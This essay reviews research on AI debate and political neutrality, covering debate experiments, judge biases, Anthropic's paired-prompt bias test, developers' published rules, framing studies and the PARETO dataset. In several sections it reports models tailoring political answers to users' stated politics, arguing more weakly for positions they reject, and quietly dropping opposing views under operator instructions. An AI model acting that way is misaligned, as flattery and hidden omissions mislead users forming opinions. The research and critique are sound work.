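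In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate true and false claims about science and technology. They required each debater to keep to one general line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position in different words. The same drift in an answer about vouchers would produce a case against them that concedes most of the case for them.

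In these debates, the side that was harder for the model to argue was usually also false. Researchers need questions with no known correct answer to test whether a model argues worse for a position merely because it wouldn't choose that position.

### Finding out which side a model would choose

A year earlier, the same group had collected 300 subjective questions for *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). Of these, 250 were moral scenarios, such as whether a scientist should continue a project after realising that the military will probably use it for mass destruction. The other 50 were contested questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

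The researchers put every question to four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered each question five times, and the researchers called its most common answer its "prior belief". "Stance" is a more cautious term, because repetition shows only that the model gives an answer reliably. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed its answer, leaving 145. This made the stances more trustworthy, but it probably also removed many of the most evenly balanced questions.

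The models then debated each other in pairs. Each model took three turns of about 200 words, and the rules forbade conceding. A less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read the transcript and decided which stance was right.

In simultaneous debates, the two debaters wrote each round without seeing what the other was writing. Every model argued both stances against every opponent, and the judge read each debate twice, with the order of the arguments reversed the second time. This gave 24 verdicts per question. In sequential debates, the second debater could read the first debater's argument before replying in the same round.

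Before each sequential debate, one model read a description of the judge and chose which stance to defend. The researchers had written each description to clash with the model's own stance. One description was of a vindictive person who approved of vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side that the judge would supposedly like, but they rarely switched when the prompt left the description out.

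### Splitting the Elo ratings

Carro and colleagues scored the debaters in two ways, both taken from Khan and colleagues. A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks the stance it defends. An Elo rating, a system best known from chess, combines results against several opponents into one number. If debaters A and B have ratings E_A and E_B, the predicted chance that A wins is

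P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

Equal ratings predict an even contest, and a lead of 100 points predicts a 64% chance of winning.

| Model | Elo rating, simultaneous debates | Elo rating, sequential debates |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 110.7 | 107.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.9 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | −35.3 | −59.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88.3 | −53.8 |

To see whether a model's own stance mattered, the researchers treated each model as two players and recalculated the ratings with eight players instead of four. One o3 player argued only for stances o3 had given beforehand, and the other argued only against them. Khan and colleagues had similarly split their debaters into those arguing for the right answer and those arguing for the wrong one.

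All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their own stance, as did single models trying to persuade the judge without an opponent. In the sequential debates, Claude Sonnet 4 was about as persuasive as o3 when each argued its own stance, but it finished well behind overall because it did much worse on the other side. The gap between sides in these debates was fairly small for both o3, the strongest debater, and Gemini, one of the weakest, so greater skill doesn't reliably close it. All four models are now old, and Carro and colleagues leave open whether the pattern will last in more capable systems.

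### A weak advocate or an unpopular side?

The judge may have given the models higher ratings when they argued for their own stances because it already agreed with those stances, not because the models argued better.

In the simultaneous debates, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave the same verdict on a question 84.5% of the time on average, regardless of which model defended which stance. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior views substantially influenced its verdicts. The debaters also seem to have agreed on many questions, since the researchers could sort the questions by the moral rule the models put first. One question was whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he doesn't have. A model told to defend the trainer will probably lose even if it tries hard.

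A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that every model argues both sides equally well, and that a model's stance matches the judge's favourite on 80% of questions. A debater that argues its own stance then wins 84.5% of the time on those questions and 15.5% on the rest:

0.8 × 0.845 + 0.2 × 0.155 ≈ 0.71

A 71% win rate corresponds to an Elo gap of about 150 points between a model arguing for its own stance and the same model arguing against it. The 80% figure is hypothetical, but agreement near that level would produce a large gap even if the arguments were equally good.

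Questions on which the debaters disagree could separate the two explanations. If o3 favours vouchers and GPT-4o opposes them, both can argue against vouchers before the same judge and against the same opponent. Only o3 would then be arguing against its own view. The comparison would still need to be adjusted for o3's greater general skill, which could be done using its results on other questions.

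### Clearer arguments that lose

Carro and colleagues also had another AI model, GPT-5-chat, compare arguments in pairs. Both arguments in a pair came from the same model on the same question, one for the model's own stance and one against it. They didn't tell GPT-5-chat which was which. For each pair, it picked which argument was more relevant to the topic, which was clearer, which had better evidence and which attacked the opponent less.

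Arguments against a model's own stance tended to be preferred on relevance, clarity and evidence, and were slightly more aggressive. Even so, the models were more persuasive when they argued for their own side.

The researchers suggest that this may be because lying takes effort. People who lie often tell longer and more elaborate stories, which a reader might mistake for higher quality. The researchers add that it's unclear whether findings about people carry over to AI systems. The explanation is also hard to accept because their limit of roughly 200 words per turn left little room for longer stories. GPT-5-chat always compared arguments for opposite stances, so the preference could come from the stances themselves. Someone who defends the trainer's lie has to find reasons and examples, which someone who condemns it can skip by relying on the reader to agree.

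The lying explanation could be tested by comparing arguments for the same stance. If it is right, arguments by models that reject the stance should look better than those by equally able models that hold it. If they don't, the advantage probably comes from having to defend the harder position.

The two results also conflict less than they first appear to, because the AI judges answered different questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to end its verdict with the stance it considered right, while GPT-5-chat had to pick which of two arguments was clearer or better supported. A judge can find the defence of the lying trainer clear and still reject it.

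The disagreement is a serious problem for anyone who wants to test an opposing case. In an invented example, a chatbot that favours vouchers writes 20 pairs of short cases for and against them. One AI judge gives verdicts and another rates quality.

| Measure | For vouchers | Against vouchers | Side that seems to have the worse advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on who is right | 14 | 6 | Opponents |
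| Clearer and better supported | 7 | 13 | Supporters |

A company that checked only the verdicts would conclude that its chatbot had argued too weakly against vouchers. If it looked only at the quality ratings, it would conclude that the chatbot had argued too weakly for them, and might "correct" the chatbot by weakening the case against.

Neither score measures the strength of an opposing case. A side can lose despite an excellent defence because it is wrong or the judge dislikes it. A text can also be clearer than the one it is compared with while leaving out its side's best argument. A grader would have to compare the case against vouchers with other cases against vouchers to notice the omission.

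Carro and colleagues list their lack of human judges as a limitation, which matters because people and AI judges find different things persuasive. When Khan and colleagues showed human judges debates by two weaker models that AI judges had rated 139 Elo points apart, the results for the two models were very similar. The 2026 experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 recruited people, but it used factual claims and didn't compare the debaters' own stances with the ones they had to defend.

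### Who speaks last

In the sequential debates, the second debater won more often than expected by chance. Each pair of models had 290 debates, so an unbiased judge should have picked the second debater about 145 times. The judge picked it far more often than that for five of the six pairs.

One explanation is that the second speaker reads each argument before answering it and has the last word. But the debaters also differed in how they got their stances. The first speaker had chosen its own, often to suit a judge's personality that Claude 3.5 Haiku never adopted. The second speaker got the remaining stance, which may often have been the one Haiku preferred.

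*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared sequential and simultaneous debates on questions with known answers, and found no significant difference in how often the judge was right. The judge could still be biased towards the second speaker, because such a bias can leave average accuracy unchanged. For example, suppose a judge would be right 75% of the time without any bias, and speaking second adds ten percentage points to a debater's chances. The judge will then be right 85% of the time when the correct side speaks second and 65% when it speaks first, which still averages 75% if the correct side speaks second in half the debates.

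Human judges may be less swayed by where an answer appears in the transcript. Khan and colleagues tested for this bias and found very little in people and the most in GPT-3.5-Turbo. But the debaters wrote at the same time, so neither could reply to the other's last argument.

The wording of the question can bias an AI judge too. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 favoured the side that agreed with the proposition, even after the researchers shuffled the labels. With such a judge, changing "Should the state give parents vouchers?" to "Should the state refuse to give parents vouchers?" could change who wins.

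It isn't clear how much speaking last helps, and this may depend on the judge. When a chatbot writes the case for vouchers and then the case against, the result is close to a one-round sequential debate. It would be fairer to write each case without seeing the other, and to vary which one readers see first.

### When one debater is better than the other

An opposing case can also be weak because its advocate lacks ability. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) predicted that stronger debaters would sometimes win even when the situation favoured their opponents. Consistent with this, o3 won 80% of simultaneous debates against Gemini 2.0 Flash on subjective questions, although each model argued both stances. If a framer gave o3 the case for vouchers and Gemini the case against, readers might easily mistake o3's greater skill for evidence that vouchers are the better policy.

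Khan and colleagues show how a poor advocate for the right answer can lead people to the wrong one. Their human judges gave 953 verdicts, including some after hearing only one adviser, and the researchers studied every wrong one. In 67% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen quotations poorly, often leaving out a passage from the story that would have settled the matter. In 26% of these verdicts, that debater had failed to respond adequately to its opponent. The judge, who couldn't read the story, couldn't know what was missing. A parent who has never studied vouchers is in much the same position when a chatbot leaves out the budget argument.

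When Khan and colleagues used stronger models on both sides, judges became more accurate, and the advantage of arguing for the right answer grew. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller benefit from stronger debaters across nine sets of questions, which included mathematics, coding and logic. Their debaters still had an advantage when arguing for the right answer, but it didn't clearly grow with skill outside the tasks where they quoted from an article hidden from the judge. So even two very capable debaters may not lead a judge to the right answer.

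A weak opponent may add nothing to a debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had one model solve a programming or logic problem and argue for its solution. A second model, the critic, chose whether to agree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five model combinations and made no real difference in the other two.

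In the two combinations without a benefit, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also did much less of its own checking once a critic had spoken, and relied on the criticism without testing it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and no people took part. Still, if human readers react the same way, simply seeing an opposing case could make them less careful. Elasky and colleagues also found that almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so one good objection helped about as much as a longer exchange.

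Someone setting up a debate can make the advocates equally able by using the same model for both sides, but that model may prefer one side. Using two models that each argue their own stance avoids this problem, but the advocates then differ in ability. A more expensive option is to have both models write both cases and keep the better text for each side.

### Judges who already have a view

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied how people's existing opinions affect AI debates. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. They then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters on opposite sides or a single GPT-4o adviser arguing for an assigned answer,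 which could be right or wrong. Afterwards, they judged the claim again.

| Participants' beliefs about Covid-19 | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven percentage points, but a single adviser made people with mainstream beliefs less accurate. Among participants who started with the right answer and then heard a single adviser argue for the wrong one, only 49% still had the right answer at the end. A capable advocate with no opponent can talk many people out of a true belief, which is a good reason to want an opposing case.

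The experiment can't show how good that opposing case has to be, because both debaters were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources and so were about equally matched. The claims Rahman and colleagues tested were also factual, whereas a researcher can't score whether a participant who changes her mind about vouchers has become more or less accurate.

The 2026 experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, which had 507 human participants across all its conditions, supports the same conclusion. About half began with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Results for AI judges were mixed. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not statistically significant. An AI judge's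 reaction to a debate is therefore a poor guide to how a person will react.

### Altering one side on purpose

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues deliberately biased four AI debates, each about who had committed the crime in a detective story. They rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to include irrelevant first impressions, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. The altered side accused the real culprit in half of the rewritten debates and an innocent suspect in the other half. Each of 369 participants read one debate and decided which suspect was guilty.

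Across all four techniques, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The shift for fallacies alone was 7.1 points, but the interval ran from −3.9 to 18.0, so the experiment doesn't show that fallacies helped. Straw men were only one of seven fallacies the researchers used. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that moved at least one AI judge towards the altered side and none away from it, so a typical clumsy straw man would probably shift verdicts less.

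These alterations were meant to make a side more persuasive, so they don't show what happens when someone tells an advocate to argue badly. It would not be difficult to make a model produce a distorted case on request. Liu and colleagues prompted a model with definitions and examples of fallacies, including the straw man. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) pushed models towards chosen debating styles by changing the models' internal activity as they generated text.

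Rewriting the debates also favoured the altered side, because the opponent's turns stayed exactly as they were in the original debate. So when the altered side misrepresented the opponent, the opponent never objected.

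## Anthropic's paired-prompt test and developers' written rules

Researchers write the debaters' instructions for each debate experiment, but a chatbot answering a parent's question about school vouchers works under its developer's standing rules. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both publish their rules, which cover opposing views. Anthropic has also built a test of whether models treat political sides equally, and four of the first six models it tested scored 94% or more. But the test compares the two sides' cases with each other, which is not what Anthropic's rule on opposing views requires.

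### What the rules ask for

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says the company wants Claude to give the best case for most political viewpoints if a user asks. It also refers to the ideological Turing test, meaning that people on each side should recognise Claude's account of their views and be willing to support it.

The first half of this rule is about how strong the argument is and the part in brackets is about how faithful it is to the view, but Anthropic writes as if they were the same thing. The budget argument against vouchers may be strong, but the teacher who cares about shared classrooms wouldn't recognise it as her view. The part in brackets is also less demanding than Bryan Caplan's original test, because Claude only has to write something that people who hold the view would support, not pass for one of them.

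Anthropic's fullest statement of how Claude should behave is a document it calls a constitution. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the constitution says Claude should treat political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour. This standard only compares how viewpoints are treated, so two equally shallow cases can meet it.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, the *Model Spec* (2025), told the model to present "the strongest arguments for each position" and to give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. The rule explicitly requires strong arguments, but it doesn't require that people who hold a position recognise them as their own. A clever budget argument against vouchers would satisfy it even if no opponent of vouchers had ever made it.

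The companies also handle unpopular positions differently. OpenAI's proportionality rule lets a model deal with a fringe view briefly. Anthropic wants Claude to give several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, which leaves Claude to judge whether a consensus exists. OpenAI settles a few cases in advance, so a model asked whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal should say that both practices are wrong. The *Los Angeles Times* gave no comparable rule for its Insights tool.

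OpenAI's sample answers fall short of its own wording. In one, a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, and an approved reply gives each side one sentence. The critics' sentence is that favouring people by group identity is a form of discrimination. Most critics would recognise that argument, but it is far from their strongest, and the reply doesn't let either side answer the other. An approved reply about taxing the wealthy gives each side a few sentences and cites no evidence for either.

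OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026. The new version drops most of the detailed guidance on style but keeps the demand for objectivity, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users and developers can still explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model must not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

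Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in which users who have told ChatGPT that they are committed Democrats should still get both camps' arguments about a Supreme Court decision, unless they ask for a partisan view. This guards against shortening or omitting the opposing case to please the reader, but it doesn't settle how good the other camp's arguments have to be.

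Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the old and new versions and finds them similar in practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in hard cases. That complaint seems to apply to the example about Democrats.

Written rules also don't guarantee behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) used 2,360 prompts and AI judges to audit 16 models against the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% compliance. OpenAI's models tended to do better at presenting varied political opinions, but GPT-4.1 did worse at avoiding political manipulation.

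### Who can lift the rules

Anthropic's list applies to its own platforms. A footnote says API users, the businesses and programmers who build on Claude, don't have to follow it. They can configure Claude to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. *Claude's constitution* applies to Anthropic's general-access models, but some specialised models don't fully fit it.

A campaign for school vouchers could therefore build a website on Claude and tell the model to limit the opposing case to two sentences. Anthropic's usage policy forbids deceptive political campaigns, but it isn't clear that a short, weak case against vouchers would count as deception. It might if the website called that case "the best case against vouchers".

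OpenAI gives operators similar freedom. In another of its examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the approved reply is "No", followed by an argument. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. In the same document, OpenAI forbids the model to steer users towards its own agenda, including by leaving out viewpoints, but allows operators to have one.

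ChatGPT itself gets more protection, because under the 2025 wording the model must not let a third party's customisation introduce biases or omissions there that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision left the order of authority between OpenAI, developers and users basically unchanged. So the same model may be required to give a reader the strongest arguments on one website but not on another, and she can't see which instructions apply.

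### How the paired-prompt test works

Anthropic published its test in November 2025, when American AI companies had a financial reason to look neutral. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* reported that President Trump had required companies doing business with the government to keep their chatbots free from political bias. Axios also noted that the order's definition of bias referred to the government's own position on disputed matters such as diversity programmes.

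The test works in three steps:

1. Researchers write a pair of prompts on one topic, from opposing political perspectives.
2. The model answers each prompt separately, without seeing the other.
3. An AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both answers and scores them.

A pair about vouchers might be "Argue that the state should give parents school vouchers" and "Argue that the state should not give parents school vouchers". Anthropic used 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task. The model's tasks include writing a persuasive essay, a story or a joke, reviewing the evidence, and giving its opinion.

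The main score measures even-handedness. The grader checks whether both answers are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair with three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. A second score, "opposing perspectives", measures how often answers acknowledge the other side, for instance with a sentence beginning "However". A third measures how often the model refuses.

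| Model | Even-handedness | Answers that acknowledge opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | below 31% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | below 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

Refusals were uncommon, from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

These are all 2025 models. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, about the same as before. With so many models this close to the maximum, the test can still identify a bad one but is little help in ranking the good ones.

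The comparison between companies is also uneven, because Anthropic ran Claude with its usual system prompt but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. That prompt, the standing instructions that open every conversation on Claude.ai, told Claude to follow the list of even-handed behaviours. Anthropic reports that system prompts can noticeably change the results, so this difference may explain part of GPT-5's lower score. For the same reason, Claude's 95% may not hold on a voucher campaign's website if the operator has replaced those instructions.

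A model can also have a high average score and still do badly on some topics. If 95% is the share of pairs that passed, about 68 pairs failed. With an average of nine pairs per topic, those failures could be scattered across many topics or include every pair on seven of them. The percentage doesn't show which side got the worse answers either.

### How far the graders agree

Anthropic had two other models regrade a sample of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time on whether a pair was even-handed. In a similar exercise with human graders, agreement was 85%. Anthropic concludes that models are much more consistent than people.

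Two graders will often agree by chance when nearly every pair passes. If each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The models agreed more often than that, but by less than the raw figures suggest. The human agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many pairs the people passed.

Consistency may also be the wrong goal for a grader. A supporter and an opponent of vouchers may disagree about whether a text presents the case against them fairly, and the opponent's answer is the one that matters in judging whether the text is faithful. A grader that gives the same verdict every time can't provide the opponent's answer.

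The disagreements between graders are more informative than the totals. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-5 and Claude differed most on Llama 4, so Anthropic's staff read some of the answers. GPT-5 had sometimes passed a pair in which one answer looked helpful and neutral but never did what the user asked. Such an answer might only say that the issue is complex and that people disagree. GPT-5 had also passed pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly better argued, with more depth and evidence. Claude had marked down both kinds of pair.

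These are the pairs in which one side gets a weak case. Both graders had the same instructions, but GPT-5 treated politeness and neutrality as enough. Claude's grading is closer to what Anthropic says it wants to measure. A developer who switched the grader from Claude to GPT-5 could publish a higher score for a model that had not improved.

### Two equally thin cases

Suppose a model answers the voucher prompts like this (the texts are invented):

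> **For.** Vouchers give parents more choice and push schools to improve. Many families want options beyond their local school.
>
> **Against.** Vouchers take money from public schools and can widen inequality. Many families want a strong school in their own neighbourhood.

The answers match in length, depth and tone, and neither offers evidence. A strict grader might call both unhelpful if the user had asked for an essay. Otherwise the pair should pass, although the case against vouchers is much weaker than the budget argument and leaves out the teacher's reason.

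Suppose an expert could rate each side's case from 0 to 10 by comparing it with the best case available for that side.

| Pair | Case for vouchers | Case against vouchers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 7 | 2 |

A grader that measures only the gap in quality between the two cases rates B equal to A and above C, even though both cases in C are far better than those in B. Two equally weak cases are less likely than two unequal ones to push a reader towards one side, which matters because Anthropic set out to measure political bias. But Anthropic promises the best case in its rule, and neither case in B meets that standard.

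Limiting both sides to two sentences may not be neutral, because the side whose reasons take longer to explain loses more. In a debate about school vouchers, "Parents should be free to choose" fits in one line and loses little when shortened. The budget argument needs more room because it depends on a voucher's value, the saving when a pupil leaves and the share of pupils who switch.

The test also doesn't consult people who hold the views being described. Under Anthropic's rule, each side should recognise and support Claude's description of its views, but the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, can't confirm that they would by comparing two texts. A model could write two cases of equal depth, one in terms its supporters would accept and the other in terms only critics would use. A perceptive grader might notice the difference, but the rubric doesn't instruct it to check for one.

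Of the three measures, "opposing perspectives" comes closest to testing whether a single answer presents both sides, but it is also the crudest. It records only whether the other side appears, so one "some people disagree" may count as much as a serious objection.

### Machine graders and tidy prompts

*AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on research its author did with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, objects to companies using their own models to judge bias. A model with a political slant may not detect it in its own answers. The researchers also found that AI ratings of political bias often differ from those of ordinary Americans. Even if the ratings were accurate, the author argues, the public would have little reason to trust a company's assessment of its own models.

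Anthropic can partly reply that it checked its results with a competitor's model, GPT-5, and published the prompts and grading instructions so that others could rerun the test. Claude also gave higher scores to Gemini and Grok than to itself, which counts against simple favouritism. None of this helps if Claude and GPT-5 share a blind spot, which is plausible when companies train their models on much the same text. Since April 2026 Anthropic has also been working with three outside organisations on a broader review of how its models handle political conversations.

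Another criticism is that each conversation in the test consists of one short request and one answer. People who argue with a chatbot about vouchers push back, repeat themselves and mention their own politics, and a model that handles a topic well in one answer may yield to the user over ten turns. Anthropic lists the single exchange among the test's limitations, along with the focus on American politics and the equal weight given to every topic. It also concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results. Some of the prompts imitate how users of different leanings might ask for help, but the test wasn't designed to isolate the effect of changing only the user's vocabulary.

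### When a change of words changes the side

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, ran that experiment on ten models. They wrote questions on ten disputed topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, each in two versions that differed only in politically charged terms. One version might use "undocumented migrants" and the other "illegal immigrants". The models answered on a five-point scale and in free text, and three of the ten then scored the free-text answers.

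Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed models. Reversals were more common on the five-point scale than in free text, at 24.0% compared with 9.8% for the open-weight models and 7.3% compared with 1.2% for the closed ones. Nearly all the closed models' reversals on the scale came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which switched sides in 20.9% of pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each switched in no more than 0.9%.

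The free-text figure is unreliable because, for the open-weight models, it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which AI model did the scoring. The paired terms also aren't perfect synonyms. "Illegal" implies something that "undocumented" doesn't, so some change in the answers might be a reasonable response to a slightly different question, though the difference in wording is a weaker excuse for a complete change of side.

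A model might support vouchers when a parent asks about "school choice" and oppose them when she asks about "privatisation". Carro and colleagues' debaters were more persuasive when they argued for their own stance, so the parent's wording could also affect whether the model makes a weaker case for vouchers or against them. This last step is a guess, because Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured which side the models took but not how well they argued.

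Telling a model about the user's politics also changed its answers. The gap between its answers to self-described liberals and conservatives was 0.61 points on the five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. Among the open-weight models tested this way, the gap ranged from 0.83 to 1.48. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. OpenAI's rule about committed Democrats targets this kind of adjustment.

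A paired-prompt test can miss such flattery, or even reward it. A model could write an excellent defence of vouchers for every supporter and an equally excellent attack on them for every opponent. Its answers would match in depth and evidence, so it would score close to 100% for even-handedness, but no user would read a good argument against her own view. That is fine if she asked for a persuasive essay, but much less so if she asked what the evidence shows. Such a model should score low on "opposing perspectives", a measure on which the best result was 46%.

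### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

In June 2026 *The Washington Post* asked six models political questions and examined their 30-word answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers, and Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, did so in half. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

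Four companies had models in both tests.

| Company | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test | Only left-leaning arguments in the Post's test |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |

A model family that scored 95% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test left out one side in more than two fifths of its short answers in the Post's. These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Many of Anthropic's prompts specify which side to argue, so its test mostly measures whether a model can treat both sides alike on request. The Post asked open questions, such as whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, so its test shows which arguments a model includes when left to choose.

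The word limit also matters, because thirty words leave about fifteen per side, and a model may drop the side it rates less convincing to make its answer more useful. Yet Gemini usually fitted both in, so the limit can't be the whole explanation. The companies also rank in the same order on both tests, which may mean the tests measure something in common. With four companies and different versions of each model, the match may also be luck, since two random orderings of four would match one time in 24.

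The Decoder cautions that sorting answers into left and right may be too simple, because on some of the topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights. A model that left out such a position might only be following the evidence. That defence doesn't cover GPT-5.5's support for higher taxes on the wealthy, since OpenAI's own 2025 rules use almost the same question to show what a balanced answer looks like. Under those rules, a user can waive the balanced treatment only by asking explicitly, and asking for a short answer doesn't count.

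A parent who asks whether vouchers are a good idea is in the same position as the Post's reporters. Anthropic's results suggest that most leading models will also give her a case against vouchers about as full as the case for them, but she has to know to ask for it.

Even a two-sided short answer may not help her much. Here is an invented one, exactly 30 words long:

> Vouchers let poorer families choose schools that suit their children, and competition pushes schools to improve. Critics object that the policy must be bad because billionaires fund the voucher campaign.

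It contains an argument from each side, so a count of one-sided answers would record it as balanced.

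## Asking both sides to approve: the PARETO study

The only argument that 30-word answer gives opponents of vouchers is the one about billionaires, and an opponent would see the problem at once. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposed measuring neutrality by asking people like her. In 2026, Stray, who works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, California, and other researchers tested the idea by collecting ratings from 7,434 Americans, which they released as the PARETO dataset.

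### Maximum equal approval

Under Stray's rule, an AI should answer a controversial question in the way that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their view, with the same percentage of each side saying so. He called this standard maximum equal approval and modelled it on Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which editors look for a text that the main parties to a dispute can all accept as an accurate account of their views. He also mentions the ideological Turing test as a related idea.

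Stray accepts an answer that persuades people, as long as both sides agree that it presented the dispute fairly. Stray rejects two simpler standards. One is to train a model never to change anyone's vote, but good arguments change votes, so the model would have to hide them or lie. The other is to tell a model to state only facts, but a writer can mislead people with true facts by choosing which ones to include.

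In the PARETO study's rule, *s*₁ is one side's average approval of a response, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *s*₂ is the other side's. A response is on the Pareto frontier if no other response does better with one side and at least as well with the other. The rule picks the frontier response with the smallest gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

Here is an invented example with four answers to a question about school vouchers.

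| Response | Supporters (*s*₁) | Opponents (*s*₂) | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Only the case for vouchers | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes |
| B. One thin sentence for each side | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | No |
| C. A full paragraph for each side | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 | Yes |
| D. Only the case against vouchers | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.39 | Yes |

Response C wins. Both sides prefer it to B, so B is not on the frontier even though it has no gap. This is an advantage over Anthropic's paired-prompt test, in which two equally thin answers can score as well as two equally good ones.

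The advantage disappears if nobody has written C, because B would then be on the frontier and would win with a gap of zero. Nobody can test every possible answer to identify the true frontier, so in practice the rule finds the best of the answers a researcher has tried.

The rule could also penalise strong arguments. Stray expects that better arguments for one side will usually annoy the other. Psychologists have found a similar pattern, called the hostile media effect, in which people with strong views see even careful news reporting as biased against them. Suppose an editor replaces both paragraphs in C with the strongest available. Each side likes its own paragraph more but resents the other one, and approval is 0.64 on both sides. The new version is then off the frontier and loses to C, even though C's arguments are weaker.

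The PARETO researchers expect the opposite. They think people will withhold approval from a weak version of their own case and from a misleading version of the other side's, which should push answers towards the strongest fair arguments for each. They may be right, but they didn't test this, because they never varied the strength of the arguments on its own.

### How the study worked

The researchers chose 20 American political issues, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers, and took two opposing positions on each from the wording of opinion polls. They then collected ten questions per issue, nearly all from Reddit, ranging from strongly in favour to strongly against. One parent, whose disabled children were largely ignored by private schools, asked why people in that position would ever support vouchers. To answer, an AI has to explain the case for vouchers to someone who has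 a good reason to dislike it.

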